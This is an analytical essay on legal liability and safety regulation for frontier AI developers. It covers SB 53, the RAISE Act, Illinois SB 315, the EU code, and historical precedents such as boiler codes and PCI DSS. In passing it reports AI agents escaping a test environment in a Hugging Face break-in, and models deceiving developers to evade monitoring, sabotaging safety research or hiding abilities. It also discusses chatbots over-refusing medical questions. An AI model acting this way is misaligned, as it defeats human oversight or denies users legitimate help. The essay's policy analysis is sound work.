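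Defendants have done better with laws that tie protection to a government agency's approval or rules. In Texas, a manufacturer that complied with a relevant federal safety standard can be presumed not liable. The plaintiff can rebut this presumption only by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld information from the government. Ford relied on the presumption in *Wright v. Ford Motor Co.* (2007), a case about a child killed by a reversing vehicle that had no sensor to detect him. The jury found for Ford, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict.

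Michigan went further in 1995 by giving drug makers near-total immunity from suits over medicines that federal regulators had approved. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in *Taylor v. Gate Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a case about diet drugs. The law blocked most such suits there for almost three decades, but Michigan repealed it in 2023, so even an immunity that works very well for defendants can be politically fragile.

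These precedents don't transfer easily to AI. Ford had to meet a regulator's standard, and the drug makers had to submit trial data to an agency that could refuse approval. A frontier developer following its own protocol has done neither.

### Bills in Congress

A federal law could pre-empt (override) all these state rules. SB 3444 would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. In April 2026, Tolomia reported that no federal law had yet settled who is responsible for a large AI disaster.

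The bills in Congress take different approaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers under a new federal cause of action, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). States could still enact stronger protections. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would offer developers relief from regulation, which is different from protection against damages claims. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, under which licensed private auditors would check large frontier developers twice a year. The California committee's summary of that draft describes audits and enforcement but mentions no protection from lawsuits.

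The RISE Act is the clearest threat to state liability among these, though only for professional tools. A broader threat could come from the wording of a regulatory bill. Congress has barred states from imposing safety "requirements" on medical devices that differ from federal ones, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that this also blocks many state lawsuits over devices that regulators have approved. If Congress used the same word in a law on frontier models, developers would argue that the law also barred negligence claims, even if no legislator had mentioned them. A clause expressly preserving those claims would greatly weaken the argument.

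### Ball's bargain and the case against it

Dean Ball, who writes the Hyperdimensional newsletter, has made the fullest argument for giving certified developers legal protection. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that government license private bodies to set safety standards and audit any developer that volunteers. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the government could withdraw the licence of any private body that ignored violations.

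Ball thinks specialists can revise technical standards faster than a legislature and apply them more consistently than juries can. His plan could also make developers more willing to investigate their models. If a certified company finds a danger and deals with it as the standard requires, a plaintiff can't use the finding to prove ordinary negligence. Some incentive to avoid knowing would remain, because the same finding might still help to prove recklessness.

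The usual objection is that a safe harbour discourages improvements in safety practice. Once a developer has its certificate, it gains no further legal protection by doing more, and it has little reason to look for a better method that the standard doesn't mention. Weil makes the same complaint about negligence, but a safe harbour is worse. A certificate would prevent a jury from following *The T.J. Hooper*, which allows it to blame a company for omitting a cheap precaution that its industry had neglected.

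Ramakrishnan's figures help show when this objection is right. Suppose the certifier requires his advanced safety regime, which costs $50 million, and a certificate removes all liability for a $200 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability with no safe harbour, his developer with $5 billion in assets would choose the basic regime, at a total expected cost of $60 million. Certification is cheaper, so the developer would buy it, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%.

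A developer with more than $200 billion would respond the opposite way. Without the safe harbour, it would pay $200 million for the comprehensive regime. With the safe harbour, it could stop at the advanced regime and owe nothing. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, adding $800 million in expected harm, and the victims would bear all of it.

So a safe harbour can improve safety at a company that is too small to pay for the damage it might cause, but reduce safety at one that could pay. The effect depends just as much on the standard the certifier sets. If the certifier accepted the basic regime, the smaller company would be no safer than before and the larger one's risk would be ten times higher. If the certifier required the comprehensive regime, the smaller company would decline the certificate, since $200 million is far more than it expects to lose without one. Ball's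 plan would do less harm than these figures imply, because it covers only misuse by others and excludes gross negligence. It would not have protected the developer in the hospital case if the customer had given the model an innocent task.

Regular revision would reduce the freezing effect. Ohio's one-year deadline is a simple way to do this, and California's agency must keep its criteria for auditors up to date. But revision only brings companies up to what the certifier already knows. To also reward companies for finding new dangers, a legislature could offer a rebuttable presumption instead of immunity, so that a plaintiff could still win by showing that a certified company had ignored an obvious danger.

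Keeping the certifiers honest is harder. Developers would choose among competing bodies and pay them, so a lenient one might attract the most customers. Ball relies on the government to revoke a lenient body's licence. But if that body had certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revocation would strip all three of protection at once. Certifying so many major developers would make the body's leniency more serious, but it might also make officials hesitate to revoke the licence.

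## Company safety frameworks written into state and EU law

California now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies began writing voluntarily in 2023. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect from 2027. The European Union expects something similar from developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Unlike the proposed safe harbours, none of these rules protects developers from injury claims, but California can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks.

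### What legislators kept and dropped

The table shows how four practices moved from company policy into law. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act duties it covers are compulsory.

| Document | Capability thresholds | Published framework | Incident reports | Outside checks | Dropped or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks (from 2023) | Voluntary | Voluntary | Vary by company | Vary by company | Any legal penalty |
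| Seoul commitments (2024) | Promised | Promised | Not promised | An explanation of outsiders' role, if any | Any legal penalty |
| EU code (2025) | Required of signatories | Goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary only where needed | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Usually required of signatories | Routine publication of the full framework |
| SB 53, California (in force 2026) | Compulsory, but the developer chooses them | Compulsory | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer must describe its approach | Audits from 2030 and a $10 million maximum penalty |
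| RAISE Act, New York (in force 2027) | Much as in SB 53 | Compulsory | Within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and penalties of up to $30 million |
| SB 315, Illinois (in force 2027, partly 2028) | Much as in SB 53 | Compulsory from 2028 | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Annual audit compulsory from 2028 | A private right to sue |

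A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic built its September 2023 policy around such thresholds, and OpenAI did much the same three months later. At Seoul, the other signatories promised to set thresholds too. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe their thresholds but doesn't set any itself. It allows for "multiple-tiered thresholds", which fit the tiers companies were already using.

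Legislators were less willing to adopt the central promise made at Seoul, that a company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. A developer can also comply with SB 53 without promising to withhold a model. The EU code comes closer to the Seoul promise. Its signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, although they write the criteria for acceptability themselves.

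The incident-reporting rules draw less on what companies had already promised. In the 2023 White House pledges, companies agreed to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws to them, which is different from reporting their own accidents to the government. California's reporting duty is narrow, since most of the incidents it covers involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

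The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in that way. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

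Compulsory audits failed twice before they passed. The final amendments to California's SB 53 removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and kept assessments of models used inside the company out of public view (California Legislature, 2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. New York's law has no audit requirement either.

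Illinois then went further than both states and further than most companies had promised. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. They must also screen the auditor for conflicts of interest and publish a report. California's SB 813 lets the state approve auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one.

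### How SB 53 works

Suppose a company used 3 × 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earned $600 million in revenue last year. SB 53 applies to it because training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. It is also a "large" frontier developer because its revenue, combined with its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million. If the combined revenue had been $400 million, the company would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about each new model, but it would not need a safety framework.

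The bill requires the company to write a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. According to the legislators' own analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", so the company could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by stating that it uses none.

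Once a company has written its framework, it must "implement" and "comply with" it. A developer that skips a test promised in the framework therefore violates a statute as well as its own commitment.

When it releases a model, the company must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can put this information in a system card, as many developers already did. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

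The company may change its framework, but after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer might therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the developer has to comply with the framework it has published, not an unpublished revision, but the text doesn't settle the point.

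A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaches its framework, makes a materially misleading statement, or fails to report an incident or publish a required document. For our company, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.17% of annual revenue. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a test that staff skipped for five models might count as one violation or five.

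Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The act gives employees a separate right to sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting dangers, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that nobody else can sue for a breach of the act itself. Under section 5(c), the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so injured people can still sue on other grounds, such as negligence, and compliance with SB 53 is no defence to a negligence claim.

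### Whether breaking a framework is automatically negligent

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court treats the breach of a safety statute as a breach of the duty of care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy after dark without the lights required by statute was negligent in itself. The jury could not excuse the driver by deciding that lights were unnecessary.

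Section 669 of California's Evidence Code codifies negligence per se as a rebuttable presumption. The plaintiff must show that the defendant violated a statute and that the violation caused the injury. The injury must also be of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the plaintiff must be among the people it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to comply with the law would have done.

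Under SB 53, plaintiffs can use section 669 against a developer that breaks its own framework. In the earlier example of a model that disabled hospital equipment and seriously injured 120 patients, the developer had followed its protocol. If the developer had instead promised in its framework to test the model on long unsupervised tasks, and its staff had skipped the test, the patients could argue that it violated the statute. An unsupervised cyberattack that injures 120 people is the kind of catastrophe the act describes, and the act is presumably meant to protect members of the public.

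The developer's best reply would be that SB 53 is a disclosure law. Its title refers to transparency, and in section 1(p) legislators say they intend "to create more transparency". In the same sentence, they add that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care", which suggests that they saw due care as separate. The developer could also object that section 669 is meant for rules written by public bodies, whereas it wrote this one itself.

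If the model had injured only 30 patients, below the act's threshold of more than 50, the developer could also argue that the law was aimed at catastrophes. A similar argument succeeded in *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), where an English court rejected a claim for sheep washed overboard from a ship without pens, because the law required pens to prevent disease, not drowning. The argument is less convincing here, because the same test would guard against both large and small accidents.

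Under *Dillenbeck*, a California jury can already hear that a company broke its own safety rule, but the company may answer that the rule was overcautious. If a court accepted the presumption of negligence under section 669, that answer would carry much less weight, because the developer would have to explain why it broke the law. Developers with the strictest frameworks would then run the greatest risk of being presumed negligent, because they would have more commitments to break than developers that had promised very little. A judge might refuse to apply the presumption for that reason.

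No court appears to have ruled on whether breaching a framework creates a presumption of negligence. Judges will more likely treat a breach as strong evidence of negligence, since legislators left the framework's content to the company. But because the law requires companies to "comply with" their frameworks, plaintiffs have an argument they lacked against purely voluntary policies.

The effect could be greater in New York, where an unexcused breach of a state statute that imposes a specific duty is generally negligence in itself. *Gilson* protects New York companies that break their own unusually strict internal policies. If the RAISE Act makes following the framework a statutory duty, a plaintiff could argue that *Gilson* no longer applies. In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is usually only prima facie evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

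SB 53 also helps plaintiffs in ordinary negligence cases. In section 1(l), legislators found that the major developers had established frameworks "as an industry best practice". A plaintiff could cite this finding against a developer that has no framework, even if the developer is too small for the law to require one. The finding wouldn't prove that any particular test within a framework is customary.

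### How the EU code works

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

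The code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter requires a safety framework, and that chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

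A company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the act. The Commission has said that it will then concentrate on checking whether the company follows the code, and it must take code commitments into account when setting a fine. However, signing doesn't create a presumption of compliance, which the act reserves for companies that follow formal European standards, once those exist.

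A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties as one that does, and must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the differences, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. It will therefore probably still have to assess its measures against the code.

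OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. The European Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

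California's attorney general can seek a penalty simply because a developer didn't follow its own framework, whereas the European Commission must show a breach of the AI Act itself and can use a broken commitment under the code as evidence. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026 but has not publicly announced one against a frontier developer.

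In a private lawsuit, a breach of the AI Act could also lead a court to presume that a product is defective under the Product Liability Directive, but a failure to follow the code would not be enough by itself.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated High in cybersecurity, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these safeguards were supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

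OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

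The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) doesn't help the company much. It promotes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". OpenAI can answer that a user steers the model through those tasks, so the tasks don't prove that it can work alone. A judge would have to decide what the framework meant before the release, and an explanation that OpenAI published with the model is weaker evidence of that than an earlier one.

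Good faith would give OpenAI only partial protection. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. If the Midas Project is right about what the framework required, an honest misreading might reduce the penalty but would not excuse the breach. The state would also have to show that OpenAI had adopted the Preparedness Framework to satisfy SB 53, since a developer can keep its voluntary policy separate, as Anthropic does.

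The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public, nor has any penalty against a developer under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027, so neither state could have imposed a penalty.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that SB 53 would be difficult to enforce because the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex fits that prediction, because it came from outsiders who compared OpenAI's published framework with its system card. They could do so only because the framework was fairly specific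 and the system card was detailed.

In late September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents while his office monitored the industry's compliance with state law more broadly, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, apparently without relying on SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims for public nuisance and violation of the Unfair Competition Law, but mentions none under SB 53.

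Bonta still relies on OpenAI's public statements about safety. He alleges that the company assured the public it tested its agents under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that they were escaping their test environment. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company for a problem every major lab had identified.

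Bonta may have chosen his claims because of the remedies. SB 53 penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with an order to surrender profits. Under SB 53, he would also have had to identify a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that the company broke, and the framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because a business that breaks another statute also violates the Unfair Competition Law.

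### Whether lawmakers copied the companies

There is good evidence that company practice shaped SB 53. Its drafters described voluntary frameworks as best practice and then required them, and they let companies use system cards as the newly required transparency reports. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support, which the legislative analysis reproduces, that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This matches the sequence Wildeford describes, in which individual policies become joint commitments, then best practice and finally law.

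The amendments suggest the same conclusion. Legislators kept requirements for what large developers were already doing, such as publishing frameworks and system cards, and dropped the audits and the larger penalties. But lobbying would also produce this pattern, because companies object less to rules that require what they already do. Established practice made the frameworks easier to pass, whoever first proposed putting them into law.

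Advocacy groups, not the companies, sponsored the bill. The California Legislature lists its sources as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to the official analysis, the bill carries out the recommendations of the expert group Governor Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That group's study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

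However, experts and companies are hard to separate. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), notes in its list of authors that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works for the state office that receives developers' reports. Dean Ball, who proposed legal protection for certified developers, advised on the study and has moved to OpenAI. These moves show how few people specialise in this subject. They came after the work and don't show that anyone acted for a company.

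In May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its policy, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al.) proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether to train or release a model. Its contributors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, later helped lead the drafting of the EU code. Where the code resembles a company framework, its drafters may have copied the company, or both may have drawn on the same earlier work.

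Companies may also have acted because they expected regulation. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, the EU was already negotiating rules for general-purpose models, and the White House pledges were to last only until regulation replaced them. Several other developers wrote frameworks only after governments asked for them at Seoul, where the companies agreed to publish before the Paris summit of February 2025. By then California had debated and vetoed SB 1047. For these later companies, government pressure came before the practice that SB 53 describes as voluntary.

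It is much easier to show that the states borrowed from one another. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that New York aligned its bill with California's, and that the California, New York and Illinois laws share nearly identical definitions and requirements. New York's legislators could therefore have required company frameworks without studying any. OpenAI has endorsed the matching state laws as "reverse federalism", in which they serve as a national standard.

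## How often private standards became legal duties in other industries

California wrote company safety frameworks into statute about two years after Anthropic published its first policy. Wildeford considers this path common and cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations and federal rules later built on them. One example doesn't show how often this happens. Private standards have become binding when legislatures copied them into statutes, when agencies adopted them in regulations, and when courts used them to measure reasonable care. There are good examples of each, but standards that companies quietly abandoned are much less well documented.

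### Boilers and payment cards in state law

By 1890 about 100,000 steam boilers were in service in the United States. More than 2,000 had exploded in the previous decade, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). No state had a boiler code. On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117.

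J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurer, who saw no sign of carelessness and thought the defect "impossible to discover". If he was right, a negligence suit would probably have failed. A rule about how to build and inspect boilers could still prevent later explosions. Massachusetts passed one in 1907, after manufacturers had complained of "needless government interference". Ohio acted after another explosion killed at least 15 people at a metal plant in Canton in May 1910.

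The first boiler laws therefore came before the private code that usually gets the credit. ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a uniform code in 1911. According to Invention & Technology, volunteers from manufacturers, users and government agencies wrote it. ASME published it in 1915, and states then began to adopt it. Manufacturers now had a reason to want regulation, because a boiler built to one state's rules might be illegal in the next.

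Legislators copied more directly from the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card networks impose by contract on shops that take their cards. In 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed a breach that exposed more than 45 million cardholders. Minnesota passed its Plastic Card Security Act that May, by votes of 122–4 and 63–1. From 1 August, shops could no longer keep a card's security code, PIN data or the full contents of its magnetic stripe, according to American Banker's *Data Security Is Fast Becoming a Matter of Law*. The act also required shops that broke this rule and suffered a breach to reimburse banks for replacing cards.

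Nevada's 2009 law requires businesses that accept cards to comply with all of the current version of PCI DSS, so the card industry can change a legal duty there without new legislation. Washington's law, signed in March 2010, makes large merchants and card processors liable to banks for breaches caused by carelessness, but protects those recently certified as compliant with the standard. Ohio's safe harbour similarly protects businesses with recognised security programmes.

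Legislators elsewhere were less willing to write the card industry's standard into law. Proskauer's *In Response to TJX Data Breach One State Enacts Legislation* (2007) reported similar bills in five other states. The Texas House passed one that would have required full compliance with the standard, but the Senate rejected it the same week Minnesota's bill passed, according to InformationWeek's *Stronger Credit Card Security Prevails In Minnesota, Fails In Texas*. In October, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed a California bill, partly because the card industry already had its own standards and could enforce them, which shows that a voluntary standard can also be a reason not to legislate.

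Graves, in *Minnesota's PCI Law*, called the statute "a small step" towards a general legal duty of data security. It mattered more to banks, because it gave them another ground for suing over stolen card data. After the TJX breach, a federal appeals court rejected banks' negligence claims because their losses were purely financial. When hackers stole card data from Target in 2013, banks sued for negligence, for violation of the Minnesota act, and for negligence per se based on that violation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let all three claims proceed in a 2014 order, and Target later settled with the banks for about $39 million.

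### Federal agencies and incorporation by reference

An agency can make a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. The standard then has the same legal effect as if the agency had printed it in full, according to ACUS's *Revised Draft IBR Report* (2011), a study for the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Readers often have to buy the standard from the organisation that wrote it.

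The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a large batch of standards this way in May 1971, prompted by a new law rather than a particular accident. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 had given the government two years to adopt existing national consensus standards without the usual public consultation. The first batch included the National Electrical Code, written by the National Fire Protection Association, a private body.

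Committees had written some of these standards as advice. OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in one about scaffolds, but in *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977) a federal appeals court refused to enforce the altered rule because OSHA had not consulted the public about the change. The following year OSHA revoked more than 900 provisions that it considered unnecessary. A regulator turning the "should" in the White House Accord into a duty would likewise need to go through full rulemaking, and would need authority from Congress to do so.

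NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* has 20,562 records of federal rules incorporating 8,719 unique standards. One standard can have many records. At least 14 are for a 1981 ASME method of analysing flue gas, which Environmental Protection Agency rules still incorporated in 2026. The figure of 8,719 is only an approximate count of private standards in force, because the database includes archived entries and government documents, such as Arkansas's hazardous waste code, and leaves out some categories of rule.

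Since 1996 US federal law has required agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. Under federal policy, the bodies that write these standards should have open participation, a balance of interests and an appeals process. A framework that one AI developer writes for itself wouldn't qualify, and one that a few leading developers wrote privately probably wouldn't either.

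Frameworks also change too often to suit this method. A federal agency incorporates a particular edition and must act again to adopt the next. That does little harm for flue gas standards, but Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in about five months. Aviation regulators are more flexible about software. They accept a private standard, DO-178C, as one way to show that aircraft software is safe, and let manufacturers propose another. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends DO-178C's documentation and outside checks as a model for AI. The EU's code of practice already works in a similar way, though its safety chapter leaves much more for the developer to decide.

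### Courts, and how cautious firms raise the standard

Courts can give a professional guideline legal weight without legislation. In the mid-1980s Harvard's teaching hospitals wrote minimum standards for monitoring patients under anaesthetic, because anaesthesia accounted for a disproportionate share of their insurer's payouts. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in October 1986. The national standards encouraged but did not require monitors that measure exhaled carbon dioxide and can quickly reveal a misplaced breathing tube.

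In November 1987 a patient at the Washington Hospital Center suffered severe brain damage during surgery without such a monitor. The District of Columbia's highest court upheld a verdict against the hospital in *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990). The evidence included the society's guideline and testimony that other hospitals already had the monitors. The guideline was advice that OSHA could not have enforced as a rule, but it helped to prove what a careful hospital would have done. A plaintiff could use the Accord's "should" in the same way.

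The standard of care can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson, 2008) gives the example of a doctor who is almost certain that a swollen lymph node is merely infected. She orders an ultrasound anyway, because a jury might blame her if she were wrong and the scan costs her little. If enough doctors do the same, the scan becomes customary and omitting it begins to look negligent. To feel safe, a cautious doctor must then add a biopsy, and the cycle repeats.

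Gibson's cycle requires a legal standard based on what people actually do, and people who consistently do more than it requires. He draws on work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell to explain that people tend to exceed a vague standard when extra care costs little and they might owe large damages even if they had met it. They tend to fall short when they gain a lot by cutting corners and have a good chance of escaping liability.

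Gibson's main evidence comes from electronic fetal monitoring, which records a baby's heart rate continuously during labour. About 1,000 of the devices were in use in the United States in 1972. The first randomised trial, in 1976, found that they did not improve outcomes, and most later studies found them no better than regular checks with a stethoscope at preventing death or lasting injury. They also led to more caesareans. Doctors nevertheless used them in 62% of live births in 1988 and 85% in 2002. Cerebral palsy was one of the main conditions the devices were supposed to prevent, but a study Gibson cites estimated 2,324 wasteful interventions for every one that might help prevent it.

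Fear of lawsuits explains only part of this. Doctors also believed at first that continuous information must be better, and manufacturers promoted the devices. But when two professional organisations approved the stethoscope for low-risk births, a pioneer of electronic monitoring argued that doctors should reject the advice because of the risk of malpractice suits. The profession's written guidance had little effect on the use of electronic monitoring, which doctors thought protected them in court.

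Gibson expects feedback to be weaker outside medicine, because under *The T.J. Hooper* courts can reject an industry's custom. Frontier developers also pay for extra tests and lose time running them, whereas a doctor may earn a fee for another scan. The upward cycle is most likely for precautions that take almost no money or time, such as a warning message or a refusal. A chatbot company unsure what a jury will tolerate might refuse more medical questions than it should, and its competitors might follow until answering them looked careless. This possibility complicates Ramakrishnan's case for negligence over strict liability, which he argues would make models refuse too often.

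For expensive precautions, the cycle could instead lower the legal standard. Gibson notes that custom can have this effect when an industry consistently does less than the law requires. A developer with few assets compared with the harm it might cause has a financial reason to take fewer precautions. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. If several developers relaxed their safeguards in response to one another, each could cite the others as evidence of normal practice, and a jury would have fewer examples of better practice for comparison.

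### Responsible Care and other disappointments

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied case of a code without outside enforcement. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989, after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes required continuing reductions in pollution, for example, but set no amounts. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had not expelled any for failing to comply.

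In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They took factories' reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals from 1987 to 1996, weighted by toxicity, and compared each factory's releases with what its size and line of business would predict. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

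Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In basic statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies. Neither method showed that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster.

The study doesn't prove that the programme made pollution worse. The stricter method could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and members may have reported their releases more carefully. The data also didn't cover accidents, which some of the codes were meant to prevent. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, possibly because the programme drew attention to them.

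Still, the findings weaken the argument that signing a code shows a company is careful. King and Lenox warned that membership could create a "smoke screen" for poor performers, who could cite it after an accident to show that they had followed accepted practice. A plaintiff could make the same point about an AI company that relies on its signature on the Accord, and the company would then need to show what it did after signing.

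King and Lenox suggested that codes need informed outsiders who can penalise companies. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, which twice passed its assessments to the federal regulator, with one case ending in a shutdown order. By 2002 the chemical association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A legislature that had written the original codes into law would have been enforcing rules the industry had dropped.

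Companies withdraw other promises altogether. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, as Wildeford recounts. In those seven years, the pledge did not become a general legal duty for American AI companies.

### Why there is no reliable base rate

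We cannot calculate from these cases what percentage of voluntary standards become law, because NIST's database records the standards that agencies adopted but nobody keeps a list of those they ignored. The percentage would also depend on what counts as becoming law. PCI DSS counts as one success out of one if a single state's law is enough, but as three out of fifty if each state is counted separately. Minnesota copied only a few of its provisions, so counting by provision would give a third figure.

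The federal figures are a poor guide to AI for another reason. Many of the 8,719 standards are test methods or specifications for ingredients such as saccharin. Agencies often adopt these because they need them to make their own rules workable, which is weak evidence that they will also enforce a company's plan for managing its own risks.

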